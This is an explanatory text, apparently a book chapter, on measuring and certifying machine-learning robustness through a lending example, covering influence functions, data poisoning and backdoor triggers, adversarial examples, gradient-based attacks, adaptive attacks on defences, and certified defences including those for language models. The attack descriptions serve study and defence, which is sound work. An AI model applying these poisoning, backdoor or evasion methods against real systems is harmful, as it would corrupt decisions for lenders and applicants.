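Suppose the lender approves an applicant if at least 55% of comparable past borrowers repaid. It has ten comparable borrowers, and six of them repaid.

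| Change to the records | Repaid | Share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 | 60% | Approve |
| Remove one repaid loan | 5 of 9 | 55.6% | Approve |
| Remove two repaid loans | 4 of 8 | 50% | Refuse |
| Relabel one repaid loan as a default | 5 of 10 | 50% | Refuse |
| Add one invented default | 6 of 11 | 54.5% | Refuse |

The approval stands if any one record is removed, but flipping a single label can reverse it, because the flip both takes away a repayment and adds a default. If the lender tested only removals, it would conclude that no single record decides this application, even though a clerk could reverse the decision by editing one label.

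The same test works on a trained model, though there is no simple fraction to recalculate. The lender deletes one record, trains the model again and compares the decisions. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. If training takes one second, testing each of the 10,000 loans takes just under three hours, and testing every pair takes about 19 months.

### Estimating a record's effect without retraining

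Influence functions estimate what retraining would show. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted this older statistical technique to machine learning. If training on n records gives the weights ŵ, then removing record z moves them by about

ŵ<sub>−z</sub> − ŵ ≈ (1/n) H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z, ŵ).

The gradient ∇L(z, ŵ) is how fast the penalty on record z grows as each weight increases. H, the Hessian, is again the curvature of the loss, now averaged over all the records. The formula is nearly the same as Halder and colleagues' for the effect of poisoned records, but it has the opposite sign because here a record is removed from the data instead of added. To get the effect on one applicant, the lender multiplies the shift by the gradient of that applicant's score. The lender has to compute H only once, and each record then takes one quick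 calculation.

We can test the estimate on the ten borrowers by treating the repayment rate w as the model's only weight and (y − w)²/2 as the penalty, where y is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default. Training gives w = 0.6, the curvature is 1, and the gradient for a repaid loan is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The formula therefore predicts that removing one repaid loan lowers the rate by 0.04, to 56%, while the true figure is 55.6%. Adding the predicted effects gives a rate of 52% after removing two loans, against a true 50%, and 48% after removing three, against 42.9%. The formula increasingly underestimates the drop because it uses the curvature from all ten records even after some have been removed.

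Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found the same shortfall in logistic regression models that classified photographs, sounds and emails. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, retrained the models, and compared the real changes with the predicted ones. Influence functions typically underestimated the change, especially when a model had about as many weights as records. They correct the estimate for each record by recomputing the curvature without that record. In logistic regression this means dividing the record's estimated effect by 1 − h, where h measures how much of the curvature comes from that record. In the example h is 0.1, and dividing 0.04 by 0.9 gives exactly the right answer for one loan. For two loans the corrected estimate is 51.1%, which is closer than before but still too high.

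With 10,000 loans and a few dozen weights, the lender can mostly rely on the ordinary formula. It is less reliable for a weight that only a few loans determine, like the one for musical instruments that 20 invented borrowers had pushed up. Removing any one of those 20 barely changes the weight, because the other 19 keep it where it is. Adding up the 20 small effects therefore greatly understates the effect of removing all 20, which is what a lender worried about tampering wants to know.

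Neural networks pose a more serious problem because the derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss and that the loss is strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single bottom. Logistic regression with the usual small penalty on large weights meets both conditions. When Koh and Liang removed the 500 most influential images of handwritten digits one at a time and retrained such a model after each removal, the results closely matched the predictions. A neural network's loss, by contrast, has many low points and flat stretches, and developers often stop training before reaching a low point.

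Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured the error in influence estimates on networks small enough to compute H exactly. They ranked training records by estimated influence and by the measured effect of retraining. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 for a tiny network trained with a penalty on large weights, but 0.508 without the penalty. In another test, it fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the network's width grew from 8 units to 50. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even the retraining results were too noisy to provide a reliable check on the estimates.

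*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) treats a language model's influence score as a measure of how the trained model responds when a sentence gets more weight. On this interpretation, the score may not estimate the effect of retraining. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction, and tested whether influence functions picked out those sentences. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but many did not contain the fact or construction itself. A developer can reasonably use the scores to decide which records to look at first, but needs to retrain the model to establish what effect a record had.

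### Dropping the few records that matter most

Influence functions also make it practical to look for small groups of records that together decide a result, without trying every group. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) proposed a method that estimates each record's influence on the conclusion, drops the records with the most influence in one direction, and repeats the analysis without them. If the conclusion changes, this shows that it was fragile, even if the estimates were inaccurate.

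One of the paper's examples is a study of small loans to about 16,500 households in Mexico. Access to the loans appeared to reduce household business profits by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. Removing one household turned the estimate into a gain of $0.40. This change of sign means little by itself, because the original estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But removing 15 households, fewer than one in a thousand, produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03, with a standard error of $2.55.

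Some other results that Broderick and colleagues tested survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data. How fragile a result is depends mainly on the ratio Δ/σ, where Δ is how far the estimate has to move to change the conclusion and σ is the noise, defined so that the standard error is σ/√N for N records. To a first approximation, dropping a share α of the records can move the estimate by at most σ√(α(1 − α)), which is about 0.1σ when α is 1%.

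That limit does not depend on N. With 10,000 records, an effect is statistically significant if it exceeds about 0.02σ, and with a million records, about 0.002σ is enough. Collecting more data therefore makes smaller effects significant but no harder to reverse by dropping 1% of the records. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) points out that p-values and confidence intervals assume the data are independent draws from the population of interest. Deleting records because of their effect breaks that assumption, so a lender can't take a small p-value as evidence against tampering.

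Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to public rankings of chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of these, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one. A standard formula then gives each model a score θ such that

P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).

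This is a form of logistic regression, so influence functions suit it well. The researchers looked for the smallest number of votes they would have to remove to put a different model in first place.

| Ranking | Votes or matches dropped | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
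| Search Arena (web search) | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

Two votes could matter so much because each recorded an upset, in which one of the two leading models lost to a model ranked below 40th. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss affects its score 19 times as strongly as a win does.

The two leading models, both versions of GPT-4, had almost equal scores, so it is sensible to treat them as tied and not to conclude that two votes could make a poor model look like the best one. The basketball result suggests that such fragility is common wherever the top competitors are close. The MT-bench ranking was much harder to change. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, but it also compared only six models, which leaves more room for gaps between their scores. The researchers refitted the scores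 after every removal, so the reversals are certain, but their search can miss smaller groups of votes that would also have reversed the ranking.

### People whose outcome depends on one record

An average or a ranking can stay the same while individual decisions change. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, asked how often one person's outcome depends on whether some other person is in the training data. They trained neural networks with and without each of 100 randomly chosen people, keeping everything else the same, including the random starting weights. They counted a person as affected if any one of the 100 removals changed that person's outcome.

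At least one removal affected about 7% of people in German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, and about 10% in Adult, US census data that the researchers used as a stand-in for creditworthiness. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers tried only 100 removals per dataset. In one case from Adult, the network was 87% confident that a self-employed 51-year-old woman with a degree earned more than $50,000. Without the record of a 39-year-old man who had left school in 11th grade and worked in the service industry, it predicted that she did not. His removal changed 603 predictions in all.

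Far fewer people were affected with linear models on both datasets, and all of them were borderline cases, with predictions within ten percentage points of 50%. The linear models were almost as accurate as the networks, with 74.5% against 75.0% on German Credit and 84.0% against 84.2% on Adult. A lender that chose the network would gain less than a percentage point of accuracy, but more of its applicants would get decisions that depended on a stranger's record.

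The 100 removals in this experiment were random. An insider trying to change someone's outcome would have more options, because they could choose which record to delete or could rewrite one. But some of this instability doesn't come from the records. On German Credit, retraining with different random starting weights changed even more outcomes than removing a person did.

### Raising the poisoning rate

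The tests so far change one record or a few. To measure the effect of more tampering, researchers poison a growing share of the training data, retrain the model at each rate and plot the results. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* did this with images of handwritten digits and images of clothing, using 8,000 training images from each set. In one series of tests, the researchers gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. In the other, they planted a backdoor by stamping a small white square in the corner of some images and labelling them all as the same class. The table gives the results for clothing.

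| Model | Accuracy lost to flipped labels (percentage points) at 5%, 10%, 20% | Backdoor success at 5%, 10%, 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.9, 3.2, 5.0 | 96.7%, 98.8%, 98.7% |
| Linear support vector machine | 5.2, 6.6, 6.0 | 99.3%, 99.5%, 99.4% |
| Random forest | 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 | 99.2%, 100%, 100% |

Flipping labels barely reduced the random forest's accuracy, and the loss even shrank as the share of flipped labels rose. This isn't evidence that flipping more labels helps, because each figure comes from one training run and only 2,000 test images, few enough for chance alone to shift accuracy by nearly a percentage point.

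The same random forest learned the backdoor almost perfectly. It was also the most accurate of the three models on clean data, and at 20% poisoning the backdoor lowered that accuracy by only 0.1 points. A flat curve for one kind of tampering is therefore no evidence that a model will resist another. The backdoor already worked at the lowest poisoning rate, 400 images, so the experiment can't show how few images would have been enough.

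*Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on models that detect attacks in the network traffic of connected devices such as cameras and factory sensors. Flipped labels did the most harm, reducing accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and neural networks were affected most, while random forests and gradient boosting, another method that combines many decision trees, were affected less. Records with invented extreme values did less damage than flipped labels. The paper compares clean and poisoned data but doesn't state what share of the records was poisoned, so its results support the ranking of models but don't show how much tampering any of them can withstand.

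The image experiments used randomly flipped labels, so the curves show the harm from untargeted corruption. A saboteur who used influence functions to choose which labels to flip could do more damage by flipping the same proportion of labels.

### Altering the application

Tests on inputs leave the trained model alone and change what it receives. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right however anyone alters them within the permitted range. For m cases with inputs x<sub>i</sub> and true answers y<sub>i</sub>, it is

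(1/m) Σ<sub>i</sub> min<sub>x′</sub> 1[ f(x′) = y<sub>i</sub> ],

where 1[ ] equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and x′ ranges over every permitted alteration of x<sub>i</sub>. A single successful alteration makes the whole case count as a failure.

Trying every alteration is impossible, so most tests use the gradient to search for one that changes the decision. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, whereas this kind of attack holds the weights fixed, computes how the penalty changes with each entry of the input, and adjusts the input to increase the penalty.

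A lender might use a logistic regression model with three inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights are 3 for income, −2 for debt and −1 for the share of available credit in use. The lender approves applicants whose estimated chance of repayment is at least 70%. An applicant who would default has a score of 0.4, which gives an estimated 60% chance of repayment. The gradient points towards a higher figure for income and lower figures for debt and credit use. If each input can change by up to 0.1, changing all three by the full amount adds 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.6 to the score. The estimate rises to 73%, and the lender approves the loan.

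For this model one step finds the worst case exactly, because the weights are the same everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, so the attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x<sub>t+1</sub> = Π[ x<sub>t</sub> + η · sign(∇<sub>x</sub>L(f(x<sub>t</sub>), y)) ].

Here η is the step size, and Π brings the input back into the permitted range if a step takes it outside. In a typical set-up from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), the attack takes 20 or 100 steps, each a tenth of the largest permitted change.

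### What the leaderboard measures

Most published figures for robust accuracy concern images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its best-known category uses CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and lets the attack change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people can barely see. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models in this category.

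*Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces some of the entries as they stood in March 2026. One model classified 88.74% of the untouched photographs correctly and 66.10% under attack. Two others did better on untouched photographs (91.10% and 93.69%) but worse under attack (65.87% and 63.89%). None of the three held first place, which in mid-2026 belonged to a larger network by Bartoldson and colleagues, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The developers of all three had worked specifically on robustness, yet under attack each model misclassified about a third of the photographs or slightly more.

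Robustness scores hold only for the stated kind of change. Across ten models, *Auto-ART* reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points between robustness under one measure of distance and the worst case over several. Details of the test also affect the scores, though much less. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and left out one of the four attacks, and its scores were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's.

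The robust models that *VanillaBench* took from RobustBench had gone through adversarial training, in which the training program keeps generating adversarial examples and teaches the model to get them right. Black and Fredrikson found that adversarial training roughly doubled the share of people whose outcome depended on one training record, and nearly tripled it on German Credit. They suggest this may happen because forcing the model to be consistent around every training record increases each record's effect on the boundary between approval and refusal. A lender that hardened its model against inflated incomes could therefore make its decisions more sensitive to tampering with the loan records.

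### Why passing a test proves little

An attack tries only some of the permitted alterations, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Suppose one attack fools a model on 40 of 100 images and another on 38, including 10 that the first attack missed. Measured separately, robust accuracy would be 60% or 62%, but the combined results show that it is at most 50%. This is why AutoAttack combines several methods and counts an image as correct only if the model withstands all of them. Adding more attacks can lower the upper bound, but a guaranteed minimum requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no permitted change can alter the answer.

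The measured figure can be far from the true one if a defence happens to disable the attack. Suppose the lender rounds every income to the nearest $10,000 before the model receives it. For an applicant who earns $54,000, a tiny change in income now makes no difference, so the gradient for income is zero and the attack can't use it to choose which way to change the income. The test finds no successful alteration of the income, and the defence appears to work. But if the applicant claims to earn $55,500, the model receives $60,000 instead of $50,000, so the rounding has made a $1,500 lie more valuable and the test has missed it.

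An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get around it by computing the gradient as if there were no rounding, then trying the altered form on the real system. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for a particular defence. If a defence instead adds random noise to each input, the attacker can average the gradient over many tries. If it rejects applications that look unusual, the attacker searches for one that wins approval and looks ordinary.

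This weakness was widespread in early research on adversarial examples. In their 2019 guide to such tests, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be ineffective. The original tests had often used standard attacks that took no account of the defence. They ask people who propose a defence to try seriously to break it themselves, and they list warning signs that a test has gone wrong: an attack with many small steps does worse than one with a single large step, an attack that may change the input without limit sometimes fails, or an attack that uses the gradient does worse than one that only tries inputs and looks at the answers. One of AutoAttack's four methods works without gradients, which helps to expose defences that only hide them.

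Software can look for some of these signs automatically. *Auto-ART* reports that its check caught 11 of 12 set-ups known to hide their gradients, although with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%. Such a check can show the lender that a good score is suspect, but it can't replace an adaptive attack, because a defence may fail for reasons unrelated to gradients.

The attacker also has the advantage of moving second here, unlike someone who poisons training data. The lender has to deploy its defence first, and applicants can then study the decisions and adjust their forms for as long as the website lets them try again.

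## Proving that limited tampering cannot change a decision

A certificate covers every change up to a stated size, including attacks nobody has invented yet, so within that limit the attacker gains no advantage from moving second. Small cases need no special method; removing each of the ten comparable borrowers in turn already proved that no single deletion could reverse the approval. But there are more than 10<sup>61</sup> ways to delete 20 loans from a file of 10,000, so a proof for the whole file has to rely on how the lender trains its models or reaches its decisions.

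A certificate can understate robustness by failing to cover a decision that no attack could change, whereas an attack-based test can overstate it.

### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gave the first such proof for deep networks whose training data an attacker can add to, delete from or rewrite. To use the method, the lender divides its 10,000 loans into, say, 100 groups. A hash function turns the contents of each record into a number, and its last two digits determine the group, so each group gets about 100 loans. The lender trains one model on each group. When someone applies for a loan, all 100 models vote and the lender follows the majority.

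Each record affects only one model, so inserting or deleting a record can change at most one vote. Suppose the winning decision has n<sub>1</sub> votes and the other has n<sub>2</sub>. A model that switches sides takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. After r insertions or deletions the lead is therefore at least n<sub>1</sub> − n<sub>2</sub> − 2r. If ties go to the original winner, the decision stands as long as this number isn't negative, so it tolerates

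r = ⌊(n<sub>1</sub> − n<sub>2</sub>) / 2⌋

insertions or deletions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

Suppose the models vote 70 to 30 to refuse an applicant, and the lender treats a tie as a refusal. Twenty insertions or deletions can at worst produce a 50–50 tie, so the applicant would still be refused. A 70 to 30 approval would withstand only 19, because a tie would reverse it. Rewriting a record counts as two changes, since it amounts to deleting the old version and inserting a new one, possibly in a different group.

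| Change to the records | Votes each change can switch | Changes a 70–30 refusal tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Insert or delete a loan | 1 | 20 |
| Replace a loan with a false one | 2 | 10 |
| Flip a label, if the hash includes the label | 2 | 10 |
| Flip a label, if the hash leaves it out | 1 | 20 |

The guarantee also covers backdoors. If models trained on the true records would refuse a particular application for musical instruments by 70 votes to 30, the 20 invented borrowers who bought musical instruments can't get it approved, however the data supplier designed them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the trigger must not work without poisoned data. The certificate doesn't help if naming musical instruments would have won approval anyway.

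The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the models and can take complete control of any model with a single record, but the lender has to meet three conditions. First, a record's group must depend only on the record itself. If the lender assigned loans to groups by their position in the file, one extra record at the top would move all the others into new groups. Second, training must give the same model every time from the same records, so the lender has to fix the order of the records and the random starting weights. Third, the models can't share anything that depends on the whole file. Levine and Feizi had to correct some existing software that rescaled every image using figures computed from the full training set. A lender that rescaled incomes by the average across all 10,000 loans would make the same mistake, and one false record could then influence all 100 models.

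The guarantee holds even if the original records aren't clean, which matters because the lender can't be sure they are. If someone has added 15 false loans and the models still vote 70 to 30 for refusal, a majority of models trained without those 15 would also have voted for refusal.

### What the vote costs

Each model learns from a small part of the data, so it is less accurate than a model trained on all of it, though the vote makes up for some of the loss. Levine and Feizi's results for image recognition depend heavily on the task. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

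| Images | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
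| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Using more models raises the largest possible lead, but weaker models disagree more often, and on the two harder tasks the second effect was larger. With about 100 photographs each, CIFAR-10 models would presumably be right between 23% and 35% of the time. Digits are simple enough to learn from 50 examples per model.

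Loans may be closer to the harder tasks. If a fifth of borrowers default, as on Lending Club, a group of 100 loans contains about 20 defaults, which is very few for fitting a few dozen weights. The lender could use 20 groups of 500 loans instead, but then even a unanimous vote would tolerate only ten insertions or deletions.

The vote loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then learn general features from the full set of images without labels, and only the labels have to stay in separate groups. With 1,000 groups, this raised the accuracy of the vote on CIFAR-10 from 44.5% to 89.0%, and for half of the test images, flipping up to 392 labels could not change the decision. The lender could rely on this version only if it trusted the incomes and debts in its records.

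Researchers have tried other ways of dividing the records among models. Bagging trains each model on a random sample of them. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, and Levine and Feizi report that its median certificate was smaller than theirs on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses every record in several models but still limits how many votes one record can affect. This gives stronger guarantees than the basic vote. There may not be much room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction needs at least n clean records, a file of N records can withstand only on the order of N/n false ones. For a lender with 10,000 loans whose models need 100 each, that would be on the order of 100 false records. If the conjecture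 is true, both the original vote and Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

### Language models

A loan decision has two possible outcomes, but a chatbot builds its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Once an attacker can change one token, a certificate for the rest of the answer no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the voting method to this case in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They distinguish a guarantee that an answer stays exactly the same from a guarantee that it doesn't become a particular harmful answer, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia. The second guarantee is often what a user cares about, and it is easier to prove because the attacker has to win votes for one specific text.

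In Ghitu and Wicker's largest experiment, 500 models voted on which of 150 software tools to use for a request. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of the same small pretrained model, with about a billion parameters, on each group. For the median request, an attacker would need to insert or delete at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the chosen tool, which is close to the maximum that 500 votes can guarantee. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the pretrained model without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, though a developer with enough processors could run them at the same time.

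The guarantees were much weaker for conversation. With 20 groups of data about people's preferences between answers, the basic vote guaranteed only about the first six tokens of an answer against a single insertion or deletion. A vote with a run-off raised this to about eight. Against nine changes, neither vote guaranteed much more than the first token on average.

Real attacks did far less damage than these figures allow for. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned a tenth of the preference data to make models bring up a chosen subject, the attack's success rate on one model fell from 48.9% to 5.7% once 20 models voted. A certificate from 20 votes can cover at most ten changes, so most of the protection they observed was unproved.

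These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. The 500 tool-choosing models started from the same pretrained weights, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could be present in every model, and they might then all vote for the attacker's answer.

### Following every possible training run

A lender may not want to replace its model with a hundred smaller ones. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that leaves the model and the training program unchanged. Alongside ordinary training, the method calculates a range for each weight that contains every value the weight could have reached under any permitted tampering.

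Suppose the lender's program processes 100 loans at a time and limits each loan's pull on the income weight to between −1 and 1. Altering one loan can change the average pull by at most 2/100, or 0.02. If the program multiplies this average by 0.1 when it adjusts the weight, the adjustment may be up to 0.002 too high or too low. At the next step, the pulls depend on a weight that is no longer known exactly, so the range of possible weights widens further. When training ends, the lender has a range for every weight. If every combination of weights within these ranges leads to a refusal for an applicant, no permitted tampering could have gotten that applicant a loan.

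Training with this method usually takes less than twice as long, according to *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025). But the ranges can become too wide to be useful, because the calculation assumes the worst for the income weight and the debt weight at once, though the altered loan that most affects one is rarely the one that most affects the other. On a toy problem with 128 records, ten weights and one flipped label, the quick calculation took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 339.7. An exact calculation took 54 minutes and gave a total width of 15.3.

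Using more data in each training step and training for fewer steps both narrow the ranges, so the method suits short rounds of fine-tuning. In a test on retinal scans, the team fine-tuned the last layer of a network on a disease it had not seen before. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 of the 3,000 new scans in each batch could have wrong labels. On handwritten digits, the method took a few seconds, while training 3,000 models to vote took about 20 hours, but the vote gave stronger guarantees in every case.

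*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* avoids loose limits on the damage by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. If the solver finishes, the lender has both the most damaging attack and a proof that no attack is worse. This has worked only for small linear models with at most 320 training records. In one test with 100 records, the solver proved the worst case within an hour for up to five flipped labels. For six or more, it gave a valid but inexact limit. The proof also applies only to one set of starting weights and one order of the records.

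### Differential privacy and pretraining

Research on privacy provides another guarantee. A training program is differentially private if changing any one record only slightly changes the probability of each possible resulting model. Under the simplest definition, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, where a smaller ε means more privacy. Programs usually achieve this by adding random noise during or after training.

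*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) showed that the same property limits poisoning. Changing k records can multiply a probability by at most e<sup>kε</sup>. Suppose ε is 0.1 and there is a 5% chance that training on the true records would produce a model that approves an insider's friend. Changing five records can raise that chance to at most about 8%, and changing 20 can raise it to at most 37%. To raise it to 50%, the insider has to change at least 24 records. At 30 records the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer gives any protection. The paper's attacks needed more records than the theoretical minimum, so the real protection may be stronger than what has been proven.

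Differential privacy is the only one of these guarantees that a developer has obtained for the full pretraining of a sizeable language model. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy, using a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. Its ε is at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the guarantee allows an extra probability of failure of about one in ten billion. The aim was to stop the model from memorising private text, and the team found no memorised text in its tests.

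As a defence against poisoning, however, an ε of 2 is very weak. If clean training had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model with a particular backdoor, six poisoned sequences could raise the limit on that chance to 16%, and with seven the guarantee would no longer limit it. Google's team sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately, so in the worst case a single poisoned document could void the guarantee. The 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments would fill about 410 sequences.

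Even this guarantee came with a large loss of ability. VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while a Gemma model of the same size without differential privacy answered 40%. The team compares VaultGemma's overall ability to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Voting would do no better at this scale. To tolerate 250 inserted documents, a developer would need at least 500 models that all agree. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. Splitting these among 500 models would leave each with 520 million. At their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. No published certificate therefore gives useful protection against the poisoning attacks that have worked in pretraining experiments.

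### Certificates for altered applications

When an applicant tampers with the form rather than the training records, a lender using logistic regression can use simple geometry to certify that small changes won't win approval. In the earlier example with weights of 3, −2 and −1, the applicant's score was 0.4 and approval required about 0.85. The straight-line distance from the application to the nearest approved one is the missing score divided by the length of the weight vector, or 0.45/√(3² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 0.12. No change shorter than that can win approval. The attack that succeeded moved all three inputs by 0.1, a distance of 0.17, which is above this minimum.

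Neural networks have no such formula, since the boundary between approval and refusal can curve in complicated ways. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get around this by adding noise. The lender makes many copies of an application and adds random amounts to the numbers in each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The network decides every copy, and the lender adopts the majority decision. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gives that decision, no change to the application shorter than

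R = σ Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p)

can reverse the majority. Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5, the radius R is about 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the application, and altering the application moves the whole cloud. The boundary could lie anywhere that leaves 90% of the cloud on the refusal side, and Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst case is a straight line perpendicular to the cloud's path. That line is 1.28σ from the cloud's centre, and more than half of the copies still get a refusal until the centre reaches it. The proof depends on the network only through p, so it works for networks of any size or design.

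The lender has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so it uses a value that p is very unlikely to fall below. If 900 of 1,000 copies give a refusal, the lender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius to 0.56. Using this lower value can make a model appear less robust than it is. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), models certified with 200 copies resisted a fixed set of attacks up to 30 percentage points more often than their certificates guaranteed.

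On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of answers as correct within a radius of 0.5 and 12% within a radius of 3. The larger radius requires more noise, which lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. The radius limits the change to the whole picture, with colour values measured from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a typical ImageNet input, a radius of 0.5 allows each to change by only a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

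Results have improved since then. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for an earlier method, and calculations that are nearly ten times as fast. Its method replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image, so the guarantee depends on how closely the approximation matches the real network. The radius is also measured differently, as the sum of all the changes to the colour values. The RobustBench leaderboard permits changes of up to 8 steps in each of 3,072 values, which can add up to 96 on the same scale, so a certificate for a radius of 3 covers only a small part of the permitted changes.

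### What a distance means on a loan form

Distance on a loan form depends on how the lender scales the entries. If it measures each one in standard deviations, and incomes have a standard deviation of $40,000, a radius of 0.64 covers a lie of up to about $25,600 about income alone. If the applicant also misstates debts and credit use by the same number of standard deviations, the radius covers an income lie of only about $14,800, because it limits the three changes combined. The lender might care about some changes more than others. Ordinary smoothing protects equally against overstated and understated income, although applicants have little reason to understate it. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that allow larger changes in some entries than in others.

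There is no natural distance between loan purposes such as "car" and "home improvement", so adding half a standard deviation of noise to that entry makes no sense. Researchers instead count how many such entries change. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) did this for a credit dataset, using models built from many one-question rules. When an applicant could change any one category, certified accuracy was 42.4% if the numbers stayed fixed and 26.1% if they could also move by a distance of 1.5. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) also found that less could be certified on US census data when both categories and numbers could change. Its method could certify more than 30% of predictions as correct at a radius of 1.9 standard deviations with no categories changed, but none beyond 0.75 with two changed.

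These certificates therefore fit some real attackers much better than others. The voting method covers an insider who adds or rewrites a few loan records, and the lender can state how many changed records the guarantee covers. A certified radius fits applicants less well, because they are more likely to tell one large lie or pick a different loan purpose than to adjust every number slightly. No model that approves some people and refuses others can give every possible application a positive radius, so some applicants will always be close to the boundary.

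In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certificates may offer more "security theater" than security. Their main objection is that a certificate concerns the input that the model receives, which may already be false. Suppose an applicant overstates their income by $60,000 and the model approves 95% of the noisy copies of their form. With σ = 0.5, the approval has a radius of about 0.82, which is larger than many honest applicants would get. The certificate proves only that a slightly different form would also have been approved. If the lie is smaller than the radius, the true form would have been approved too, but the lender doesn't know how large the lie is.

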